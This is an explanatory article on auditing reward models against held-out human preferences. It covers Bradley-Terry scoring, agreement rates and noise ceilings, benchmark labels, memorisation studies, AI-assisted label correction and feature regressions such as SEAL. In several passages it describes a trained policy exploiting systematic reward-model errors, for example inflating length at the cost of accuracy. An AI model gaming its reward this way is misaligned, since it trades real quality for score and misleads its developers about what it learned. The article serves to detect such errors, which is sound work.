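# Auditing Reward Models Against Held-Out Human Preferences

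## What a reward model is and how it can be wrong

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. A higher score is supposed to mean that people would like the response better. Developers use reward models to train language models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, and a model produces too many answers during training for people to read them all. Engineers call the model that learns from the scores the policy.

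Training pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. An auditor therefore compares the scores with human judgements that the developers did not use to train the reward model (held-out data) and looks for a pattern in the disagreements. It helps to understand first what the score represents, because some obvious interpretations are wrong.

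### From human choices to a trained policy

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

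A person sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In some interfaces, the person also rates how much better it is, for example on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Most developers then discard this rating, as Lambert describes, and record only which response was "chosen" and which was "rejected". Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Developers like comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But "chosen" only means better than the other response, so both may be correct or both may be wrong.

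To turn these records into a scorer, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single number, r. They connect the number to the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. With each strength written as e raised to the power of a score, the formula becomes

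P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. The predicted probability that a person will choose A is sigmoid(2 − 1), or about 0.73. During fitting, the penalty for each pair is the negative natural log of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person chose B, it is 1.31, and the adjustment to the network is larger. The formula is a convenient approximation of how people choose, and Lambert warns against treating it as a law of nature.

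If a reward model scores two responses to a prompt 2 and 1, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 0.73. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the difference at 1, so the prediction is still 0.73. In general, (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B) for any c. Because the two responses in a pair always answer the same prompt, c can differ between prompts without changing any prediction. The comparisons therefore don't determine the level of the scores. If an answer about income tax scores 7 and a limerick scores 2, the tax answer isn't necessarily better. In practice one network scores all the prompts, so the levels are hardly arbitrary, but nothing in the fitting ties them to quality.

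The last step is training the policy. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards the higher scores. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In symbols, training raises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to the response, π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward is only a proxy, and past some point further gains in the score make the output worse (overoptimisation). A reward model can also do its work without any training of the policy: in best-of-n, the developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The free constant does no harm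 there, since all n responses share a prompt.

### Scorers, judges and implicit rewards

The network described so far, which outputs a single number, is a scalar reward model. Many developers now use a language model as a judge instead. The judge receives written instructions, the user's request and the responses, and gives a verdict in words or numbers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, describes a judge that reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness, and then ranks them. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another open model, the judge compares every response with a fixed reference response, and the reward is based on the judge's confidence that the new response would win. A judge of this type can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that adding a second checker,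 which lowers the judge's own training reward when this happens, produced gains of 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark tried.

A judge can also work from a rubric. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models to search the web and write long answers with citations, attaches a list of weighted criteria to each question. The judge marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the weighted marks make up the score. Anyone can read the rubric to see what is rewarded, but strengths that no criterion mentions add nothing to the score.

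Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate scorer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) accordingly describes DPO and its variants as methods that remove the explicit reward model. There is still a reward, though an implicit one. Some algebra shows that the policy which maximises the penalised objective above satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends on the prompt alone.

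Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the prompt term, for the same reason that the added constant cancelled. The remaining penalty depends only on the probabilities from the policy and its starting model, so developers can fit the policy directly to the preference pairs. An auditor can compute the implicit reward for any response and test it on held-out pairs like any other score.

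Nobody has shown that one of these forms is best in general. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters. However, scalar models gained little from growing to 70 billion, while judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which judges generalised better than Bradley-Terry scorers and left the policy less room to exploit mistakes. But *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on picking the one good response out of four, and a scalar model with only 8 billion parameters had the highest average score, 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored 79.5. The paper also notes reports that direct methods such as DPO often work better in actual training, whatever a reward model's benchmark score.

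Reinforcement learning on language models no longer takes all of its reward from learned preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem and give a positive reward if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this method as the RLHF objective with a correctness check in place of the reward model. According to *Where and What to Reward?*, such checks now dominate training in mathematics and logic, while learned reward models are used for open-ended prompts. Reports on individual models fit this division. *Step 3.5 Flash* splits its reinforcement learning into a part with verifiers and a part with a preference judge, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* has an RLHF stage whose data include votes from Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Generative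 Reward Models* (2026) studies learned rewards for creative writing, where an automatic check is hard to imagine.

Learned rewards can also be useful on tasks with automatic checks, such as coding, where a program can run tests. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds a rubric-based judge when collecting training data for coding agents, to encourage good working habits and discourage bad ones. Still, learned rewards matter most on tasks with no answer key, where their mistakes are also hardest to notice.

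### Random and systematic error

The reference judge in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* agrees with 79% of held-out labels derived from readers' votes on pairs of stories. For the other 21%, either the judge or the label could be wrong.

The judge's disagreements with readers may be random. It scores some stories slightly too high and others slightly too low, with no connection to any recognisable feature of the stories, and some of the votes are themselves inconsistent (label noise). Over many stories these errors roughly cancel, so the average score for a group such as long stories is about right. The disagreements may instead be systematic, meaning that they recur with a feature, a kind of prompt or a group of people. For example, the judge may keep scoring stories with ornate first paragraphs too high, do badly on comedy, or depart from the choices of one group of readers.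 Averaging over more stories measures a systematic error more precisely but does not remove it.

A reward model's error is called random here if it is unrelated to any feature that someone has examined, so it can stop counting as random when someone examines a new feature. The scores themselves don't vary by chance, since a scalar reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time.

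The difference between recurring and scattered errors matters for training because a policy can learn to exploit a recurring error. If the reward model overrates ornate openings, for example, the policy can easily learn to write one for every story. Scattered errors have no pattern to learn, but picking the highest-scoring response out of many still tends to select responses that were overrated by chance.

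### Inclusion and exclusion errors

A reward model resembles a proxy means test, which governments use to send money to poor households when they cannot observe what most households consume. The government surveys a sample in detail and runs a regression of consumption on things an official can easily see, such as the type of toilet, the roofing material and the size of the family. It then uses the result to score everyone else. In both cases, a score that is easy to compute is fitted to a measurement that is hard to collect, then applied where that measurement is missing.

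Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2016), in *A Poor Means Test?*, checked such scores against surveyed household consumption in nine African countries. The inclusion error rate is the share of households accepted as poor that are not poor, and the exclusion error rate is the share of poor households that the test misses. (They credit the terms to Smolensky and colleagues in 1995, and the distinction to Weisbrod in 1970.) With the poverty line set at the poorest fifth, a basic version of the test had an average inclusion error rate of 48% and an exclusion error rate of 81%. Part of the error was systematic, because an ordinary regression tends to overestimate the living standards of the poorest and underestimate those of the richest. The test is therefore prone to miss the people the programme is for.

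This literature also contains a warning about the measurement that serves as the standard. Gazeaud (2020), in *Proxy Means Testing Vulnerability to Measurement Errors?*, used a survey experiment in Tanzania to show that non-random errors in reported consumption distort the weights in the score. They cut its predictive performance by 5% to 27%, and raised the incidence of targeting errors by 10% to 34% when poverty had an absolute definition. And some apparent errors are not the score's fault at all. The World Bank book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* gives the case of a family that loses its income a few days before the survey and has not yet applied for help. It shows up in the data as an exclusion error, though nobody turned it away. An auditor of reward models should expect both problems, since human choices can lean consistently in a direction that nobody intended, and people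 may have judged under conditions that no longer hold. (Whether a person's choices track that person's welfare is a further matter.)

For a reward model, an inclusion error means accepting what people judge bad or scoring it too high, and an exclusion error means rejecting what people judge good or scoring it too low. Papers on reward models mostly use other terms, such as biases, spurious or spoiler features, and blind spots. Lambert, for instance, lists the undue influence of a response's opening words, flattery of the user, long-windedness and formatting habits as biases in preference data that can pass into the trained model. These terms are useful, but they do not always make clear whether an error is one of inclusion or exclusion.

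In an invented example, people rate 1,000 responses individually as good or bad, and the reward model accepts those that score above a cut-off. Using the same cut-off for every prompt requires scores with a common zero, which the Bradley-Terry fit does not provide. The auditor could instead use a judge that gives absolute ratings, or score each response relative to a fixed reference response for its prompt.

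| | Reward model accepts | Reward model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge good | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| People judge bad | 110 | 290 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The reward model judges 800 of the 1,000 responses correctly. Its inclusion error rate is the share of accepted responses that are bad, which is 110 out of 620, or 17.7%. Its exclusion error rate is the share of good responses that it rejects, which is 90 out of 600, or 15%. The two rates therefore have different denominators. Dividing the 110 by the 400 bad responses gives 27.5%, which is also a valid figure, but it measures the share of bad responses that the model accepts.

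The table doesn't show whether the errors are systematic. Suppose the auditor reads the 110 bad responses that the reward model accepted and finds that 88 of them, or 80%, run to more than 400 words. This would mean little if 80% of all the bad responses were that long, so the auditor also reads the 290 bad responses that the reward model rejected, and finds only 58 long ones. The reward model therefore accepted 88 of the 146 long bad responses (60%) and 22 of the 254 short ones (9%), which is a systematic inclusion error. This does not prove that length itself raises the score, because something that usually comes with length might be responsible, and it takes controlled edits to separate the two. The auditor also needs to compare the 90 good responses that the reward model rejected with the good ones it accepted. If most of the rejected ones were answers that admit uncertainty, and such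 answers were rarer among the accepted ones, the exclusion error would be systematic as well.

### Why one misranked pair is not enough

Most human data come as preference pairs, and a pair contains less information than two ratings. If people chose A over B but the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, the model is wrong unless the human choice was a slip. But we can't tell from the pair alone whether A's score is too low, B's is too high, or both.

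Suppose the correct scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, but the reward model gives A 1 and B 2. Its score is one point too low for A and one point too high for B. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves A's predicted chance of winning at 27%. Adding 1 gives scores of 2 and 3, so A is exactly right and B is two points too high, which is an inclusion error. Subtracting 1 gives scores of 0 and 1, so B is exactly right and A is two points too low, which is an exclusion error. No number of votes on these two responses can distinguish the three versions.

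Brown and colleagues point out that if a poverty programme accepts exactly as many households as are poor, each poor household it misses leaves a place for one that is not poor, so the two error rates are equal. A preference pair is the smallest case of this, with one place and two candidates, so choosing the wrong response also means rejecting the right one.

Scoring more responses to the same prompt makes it somewhat easier to tell which score is wrong. The main format of *RewardBench 2* has one good response and three bad ones. If the good response beats two of the bad ones and loses to the third, that suggests the third's score is too high. If it loses to all three, that suggests its own score is too low. Malik and colleagues also include questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, they check that every correct answer outscores every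 incorrect one, and that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones.

To tell errors of inclusion from errors of exclusion, an auditor needs either absolute ratings or an analysis of features. Ratings of single responses fill in the table above directly, provided the scores have a usable zero. Feature analysis can work from pairs alone, if there are many of them. The auditor records how the two responses in each pair differ, such as in length or number of factual mistakes, and estimates how much each difference affects people's choices and how much it affects the score. If extra length raises the score but doesn't affect people's choices, the reward model rewards something people don't value, which is an error of inclusion. If a factual mistake strongly puts people off but barely lowers the score, the model gives accuracy too little weight,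 which is an error of exclusion.

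## Testing scores against held-out human choices

The most direct way to audit a reward model is to count how often its scores agree with choices that people have already made. The resulting percentage is simple to compute but easy to misinterpret, because people's choices are noisy and response pairs that look new may resemble the training data more closely than intended.

### The basic audit

The developer first sets some preference pairs aside and trains the reward model on the rest. The auditor then uses the reward model to score the two responses in each set-aside pair separately, and records which scored higher. The agreement rate is the share of pairs in which the person preferred the higher-scoring response. Guessing gives 50%. Auditors often drop pairs that the person called a tie, so the rate covers only pairs on which the person had a preference.

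If the reward model agrees with 740 of 1,000 choices, its agreement rate is 74%, with a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (about 2.7 points) either way, from 71.3% to 76.7%. This calculation treats the pairs as independent. If 50 people each judged 20 of them, each person's taste affects 20 pairs, and the true interval is usually wider. The auditor can allow for this by drawing 50 people at random with replacement from the original 50, recomputing the agreement rate on their pairs, repeating this a few thousand times, and taking the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

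The agreement rate depends only on which response scores higher, but the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people will prefer the higher-scored response. To check calibration, the auditor groups the pairs by that probability. Where the predicted probability is 80%, people should choose the higher-scored response about 80% of the time. If they choose it only 65% of the time, the reward model is overconfident. With 200 pairs in the group, chance can move the observed share by about 5.5 points either way, so small differences are weak evidence of miscalibration.

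A reward model can have a high agreement rate and still be poorly calibrated. Doubling every score leaves the agreement rate unchanged, but a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2, and the predicted probability rises from 73% to 88%. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training usually depends on their size as well.

The last step is to break the results down by kind of prompt. An overall agreement rate of 74% could come from 900 general questions at 77% and 100 medical questions at 47%, in which case the reward model does no better than chance on the medical questions. Small groups have wide intervals, though. At 74%, the interval for 100 pairs is 8.6 points either way, and an auditor who looks at 20 groups should expect about one to fall outside its 95% interval by chance. The auditor therefore needs to check a surprising result on a fresh sample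 before drawing conclusions from it.

### The noise ceiling

An agreement rate of 74% may be better than it sounds, because people disagree with each other and 100% is usually out of reach. Suppose several people judge each pair of responses, and each person's label independently matches the majority preference with probability 0.8. Two people give the same label when both match the majority or both depart from it, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A scorer that always matched the majority would agree with a single person's label 80% of the time, and this limit is called the noise ceiling.

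The same reasoning gives an estimate of how often the reward model matches the majority view. Call that rate a. If the model's errors are independent of the rater's, then

0.74 = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a), so a = (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9.

The observed 74% therefore implies 90% agreement with the majority view. Dividing by 0.6 also widens the interval from ±2.7 points to ±4.5 points.

The 0.8 is itself an estimate, normally calculated from how often two people agree, and the calculated value of a is sensitive to it. If two people agreed 63% of the time instead of 68%, that value would be 97%. If they agreed 73% of the time, it would be 85%. Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose labels match the majority view 95% of the time on the easy half of the pairs and 65% on the hard half. The average is still 80%, but two people now agree 72.5% of the time, so an auditor who assumed all pairs were equally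 hard would put the ceiling at 83.5%.

A more serious problem is that raters and reward models can make the same mistakes. A hurried rater may pick the longer response without reading either, and a reward model trained on such choices will learn to favour length. When both wrongly pick the longer response, the audit counts it as agreement. Suppose the reward model and an individual rater each match the majority view on 80% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 4% of pairs and the agreement rate would be 68%. If they are both wrong on 7% of pairs, the agreement rate is 74%, and the correction gives 90% instead of the true 80%.

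Errors that most raters share are even harder to detect, because they become the majority view. If most raters miss a false claim in a fluent answer, the agreement ceiling will look high, and the audit will count the reward model as correct when it misses the claim too. Adding more raters of the same kind only strengthens the mistaken majority.

### What has to be held out

A random split of the pairs is not enough. If a prompt appears on both sides of the split, the reward model may already have trained on the same responses or close variants. If the same people appear on both sides, it can do well by having learned their particular tastes. If the same language models generated the responses on both sides, it can do well by recognising which model generated a response. For example, if people usually prefer model A's answers to model B's, a reward model that scores A's typical phrasing highly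 will agree with most of the held-out choices, even if it is insensitive to everything else in the answers.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for this kind of learning in two public datasets. In PRISM, 1,396 people chatted with language models and rated the replies, which gave about 57,900 preference pairs. The first replies in each conversation came from a pool of 21 models. In the English part of Community Alignment, roughly 770 people produced about 137,000 pairs, but a single model wrote all the replies.

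For each dataset, they trained the same small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as a reward model 25 times on different subsets. Each person's pairs were in 20 of the subsets but not the other five. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the person's choice received from reward models trained on the pair with the average from those that weren't. The pair's memorisation score is the first average minus the second, so averages of 0.9 and 0.4 would give a score of 0.5. The reward models reached accuracies of 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community Alignment. Their accuracy was slightly higher after one pass through the data, at 65% and 72%, but training continued for three passes to study memorisation.

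The next step was to predict each pair's memorisation score from 84 features of the responses and from what the datasets record about users and models. In PRISM, the best predictor was which models had written the two replies, although the reward models never received the models' names. When the person had chosen a reply from a generally unpopular model, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs and moderately worse on pairs they had trained on. They also ranked the 21 models that wrote the replies in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.81 to 0.85. Favouring popular models is partly legitimate, since better models write better answers on average, but it leads to errors when the popular model writes the worse answer.

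Reward models can't use this shortcut on Community Alignment, because every reply has the same author. They did much worse on unseen choices by people who had not studied beyond secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or choice of topics. But nearly all of the group had joined in a second round of recruitment aimed at less educated people, so the reward models had apparently memorised some still unidentified trace of how the dataset was collected.

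The same study found that much of the reward models' memorisation was of pairs where people had a strong preference, which should have been easy anyway. On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple cues, such as length and compliance with the request. These findings are associations, and the scores are rather noisy because each pair had five held-out runs. However, a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results.

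Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole response models. Their own splits separated users but not response models, so it is unknown how far the 63% agreement rate would fall on replies from unfamiliar models. An auditor can find out by keeping a few response models out of training and reporting results on their pairs separately. It also helps to run a baseline that ignores the text and picks the reply from whichever of the two response models people usually prefer. If this baseline does nearly as well as the reward model, the agreement rate is weak evidence that the reward model can judge individual answers.

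### What the benchmarks treat as truth

Most published figures come from shared benchmarks, which differ in their definition of the right answer. Some use the choices of actual users, while others use correctness labels, which record whether a response meets a standard such as passing a test or containing no factual mistakes.

The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, appeared in 2024 with 2,985 prompts and two responses to each. Its four parts cover chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how RewardBench's makers took many pairs from existing tests of chatbots and checked the labels by hand. They added responses written to mislead a judge, correct programs beside buggy ones, and requests that a model should or should not refuse. The "chosen" responses are therefore mostly the ones the makers considered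 better, not a sample of what ordinary users pick.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. These steps make it less likely that a reward model has trained on the prompts, but most of the labels don't come from people choosing between responses.

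| Part | Prompts | Source of the label | Score of the top model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on whether a response is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check of every item | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies a rubric, then a manual check of every item | 96.7 |
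| Focus | 495 | Bad responses answer a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 |

The last column shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model that averaged 84.1. Newer reward models may have since scored higher. The average gives each part the same weight, so the 102 prompts on ties count as much as the 495 on focus. A result of 66.3% on 160 prompts has a margin of error of about 7 points.

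These percentages are not comparable with agreement rates on pairs. With four responses, guessing gives 25%. A scorer that ranks the good response above any single bad one 90% of the time would rank it first 0.9³ = 73% of the time if the three comparisons were independent. The comparisons share the same good response, so the real figure is probably somewhat higher. Malik and colleagues report that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, and part of that drop comes from the extra responses.

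Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), tests human preference and correctness separately. Its human-preference set contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, where voters don't know which two models they are comparing. The set covers 20 models, which appear about equally often, and more than 121 languages, though over half the prompts are in English. Filtering removed duplicates, personal information and conversations flagged by a moderation program.

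Frick and colleagues compute the agreement rate without ties and test whether the reward model would rank the 20 models in the same order as the voters did. Ranking correlations are vulnerable to the shortcut in the memorisation study, since a reward model could do well by learning only which models people like. Anyone with access to the site's votes can remedy leakage over time by collecting a new set of votes on newer models.

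PPE's correctness set uses five existing tests with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, science and coding. Four language models each answered every prompt 32 times, and a program marked the answers. The benchmark pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so a reward model can't score well by recognising which model wrote each answer. In October 2024, the reward model or judge with the highest average score preferred the correct answer 69% of the time across the five tests, but only 59% of the time on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where one judge reached 63%. Frick and colleagues assume that expert humans would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. That is plausible for experts who check the answers, but an Arena user who asks a hard science question may be unable to tell which answer is correct.

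A high score on one kind of label does not guarantee a high score on the other. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected users' choices between replies that used the system's memories of them and replies that did not. The Skywork model that had averaged 84.1 on RewardBench 2 agreed with 52.9% of these choices, close to guessing, and GPT-5.2 as a judge agreed with 58.1%. Both chose replies that used the memories more often than the users did, so part of the error was systematic. RewardBench 2 does not test the use of personal memories, so a developer could not have detected this problem from its score.

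### Two reward models on the same votes

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed a reward model to compare 18 language models in *DualEval*, so they first checked two candidates against human votes. One was a private model that Arena built from a 32-billion-parameter base and trained on over five million human preference pairs. The other was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public model that averaged 78.4 on RewardBench 2. The check used 376 pairs of replies to everyday prompts, each pair with a winner chosen by a human voter. The private model picked that winner 74.2% of the time and the public one 59.6%.

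The 95% intervals are about ±4.4 and ±5.0 points, so sampling error does not explain the gap. On 120 mathematics pairs, the scores were 87.5% and 70.8%. On 200 pairs about other specialist knowledge, they were 71.5% and 65.5%, and the intervals overlap widely. Since both models scored the same pairs, the better test would count the pairs that only one got right, but the paper does not give that count.

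The 74.2% is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues describe the votes as held out but don't explain how Arena separated them from the private model's five million training pairs. Both sets come from the same site and may share users and response models, even if they have no pair in common. The private model's lead could therefore mean that it predicts human preferences better in general, that it is fitted more closely to Arena's voters, or both. Each pair also has only one vote, so nobody can estimate a noise ceiling in the usual way, from how often two people agree on the same pair.

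The two reward models' rankings differed more than their agreement rates might suggest. Li and colleagues ranked the 18 language models on 500 everyday prompts using each reward model's scores alone, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.25. On coding, mathematics and specialist knowledge, the private model's rankings correlated with Arena's public leaderboards at 0.85 to 0.87, and the public model's at 0.25 to 0.54. Random errors largely cancel over hundreds of prompts, so the public model's low correlations point to systematic errors that favour some language models over others, unless the language models are so closely matched that small errors reorder them.

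The paper also reports very good calibration on pairs from Arena, with an average gap of 0.01 to 0.03 between predicted and target probabilities. But the targets come from the reward model's own scores, so the result shows that *DualEval*'s statistical model reproduces those scores. It doesn't show whether people choose the favourite as often as the scores imply.

### Correcting the labels

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched for wrong human labels in the 8,552 test pairs of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless replies. For each pair, they found 15 others with similar prompts, showed these one at a time to the language model Qwen3.5-9B as worked examples, and measured how each example changed the probability the model gave the human choice. They flagged the 450 pairs with the most unusual results.

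Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that had lowered the probability most, and judged whether either label was objectively wrong. It confirmed 191 errors. In one, a user who has been drinking asks about driving, and the human label favours a reply that suggests a test drive over one that suggests a bus or a taxi.

The total of 191 wrong labels is less certain than that example. Gemini marked the label as wrong in 31.5% of the flagged pairs, but also in 18.4% of pairs drawn at random. If it is right about the random pairs, the split contains more than 1,500 wrong labels. If it marks too many labels as wrong, some of the 191 are probably correct.

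Song and colleagues repeated the arbitration with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three arbitrators confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. Gemini reported an error in 38.4% of the flagged pairs, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. All three reached the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance if each had given verdicts at random with those frequencies.

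As further evidence, Song and colleagues report that three language models, asked which response was better, rejected the human choice on 73% to 83% of the 191 confirmed errors, compared with 35% to 39% of the whole test split. But the flagging procedure had selected pairs partly because a language model judged the human choice implausible. Even on flagged pairs that Gemini cleared, the three models rejected the human choice 53% to 61% of the time. The rate is higher on the confirmed errors, but the models and the arbitrators may share assumptions that people don't, as the paper acknowledges.

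The corrections had little effect on the overall score. A Qwen3.5-9B model trained with DPO agreed with 68.5% of the original labels, and with 69.2% after Song and colleagues reversed 142 labels and deleted 49 pairs. A more aggressive clean-up could change the score much more, especially if it examined only the disagreements. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with 74% agreement, if an arbitrator reviews the 260 disagreements and reverses 52 labels, agreement rises to 79.2%. The arbitrator has not reviewed the other 740 labels. If 37 of them are also wrong, correcting those as well would lower agreement to 75.5%.

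When an AI arbitrator has corrected some of the labels, a score measures agreement with people on some pairs and with the arbitrator on the rest, so it will tend to favour reward models that resemble the arbitrator. This may be acceptable if the purpose is to test factual accuracy or compliance with a safety rule, but the labels should then be described as correctness labels. For example, Gemini was instructed to prioritise harmlessness over helpfulness, but a rater who weighed the two differently did not necessarily make a mistake.

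AI arbitrators are still useful for finding labels that deserve a second look. To keep the audit about human judgement, several new raters could judge both the flagged pairs and a random sample of unflagged pairs, without seeing the original labels or the AI's verdicts. The random sample gives a baseline for how often new raters overturn an ordinary label, so an auditor can tell whether the flagged labels are unusually bad. The auditor can also use the repeated judgements of that sample to estimate the noise ceiling.

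## Tracing errors to features of the responses

An agreement rate shows how often a reward model disagrees with people, but not what those disagreements have in common. Reading the misranked pairs helps only a little, because two responses usually differ in many ways. An auditor can use regression to consider these differences together. If a feature has clearly different weights for people and for the reward model, it may point to a systematic error.

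### Two regressions on the same pairs

The auditor takes a set of held-out pairs and labels both responses in each pair for every feature of interest. A program can count words, but a person or a language model has to judge accuracy. The auditor then subtracts response B's value from response A's and divides the result by the standard deviation of these differences across all pairs. A difference of 1 is now a typical difference for that feature, whether the feature is length or accuracy. The first regression is

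P(people choose A) = sigmoid(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …),

where each d is a standardised difference and each b is the coefficient that best fits the choices. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the gap between two scores. The second regression uses the same differences, but its outcome is whether the reward model scored A higher.

The coefficients are in log-odds per standard deviation, and the sigmoid turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose the regressions give these results:

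| Feature | Coefficient for people | Coefficient for reward model | People choose the response with more of it | Reward model prefers the response with more of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.1 | 0.4 | 52% | 60% |
| Factual accuracy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 62% | 52% |

The percentages apply to pairs that differ by one standard deviation on that feature and are otherwise equal. Length barely affects people's choices, but the reward model picks the longer response 60% of the time, which is an inclusion error. Accuracy matters a good deal to people but barely affects the reward model's choices, which is an exclusion error. The two errors can combine. If A is one standard deviation longer and B is one standard deviation more accurate, the log-odds that people choose A are 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, or 40%. The log-odds that the reward model chooses A are 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, or 57%. A policy trained on these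 scores would learn to make responses longer even when that makes them less accurate.

The two sets of coefficients may differ in overall scale even though their units are the same. Careless raters make choices less predictable, which pulls all of the people's coefficients towards zero, whereas a scalar reward model always ranks the same two responses the same way. All of the model's coefficients could therefore be 1.5 times as large as the people's even if the features had the same relative weights in both sets. A difference in scale can't explain the example, in which the model's coefficient for length is four times the people's and its coefficient for accuracy is a fifth of theirs.

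With 1,000 pairs and unrelated features, each coefficient has a standard error of roughly 2/√1,000, or 0.06. If the errors in the two regressions are independent, the gap between two coefficients has a standard error of about 0.09, so a gap of 0.3 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the gap rises to 0.2, and a gap of 0.3 would be weak evidence of a real difference.

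### SEAL

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) reports a large regression of this kind on reward scores. It used 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model was trained on three other datasets, covering web-based question answering, summarisation and instruction following. The later one was trained on those and HH-RLHF, so comparing the two gives an idea of what HH-RLHF added.

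GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response for 19 features. Two were the qualities that the dataset was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness. Revel and colleagues call the other 17 "spoiler" features. They include eloquence, positive sentiment, refusal and breaches of privacy. For each reward model, they then fitted

score = constant for the prompt + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + error,

where each f is usually 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The constant (a prompt fixed effect) absorbs everything the two responses share, including the arbitrary level of the scores for that prompt. With two responses per prompt, the method amounts to regressing the gap in scores on the differences in features.

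| Feature | Coefficient before HH-RLHF | Coefficient after HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

The earlier model scored a harmless response 0.85 points below an otherwise similar harmful one, and the later model scored it 2.09 points above. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.09 predicts an 89% chance that people prefer the harmless response. The coefficient for eloquence fell but stayed well above zero.

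*SEAL* can't show whether 0.81 is too much for eloquence, because it doesn't include a regression of human choices on the same features. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 32% of the chosen responses and 27% of the rejected ones as eloquent, so people may well value eloquence to some extent. Revel and colleagues did run a regression to predict which pairs the later model misranked, and found that misranking was more likely when the rejected response was eloquent, harmless or positive in tone. But any scorer that rewards eloquence will tend to misrank pairs in which people rejected the eloquent response, even if it rewards eloquence by exactly the right amount.

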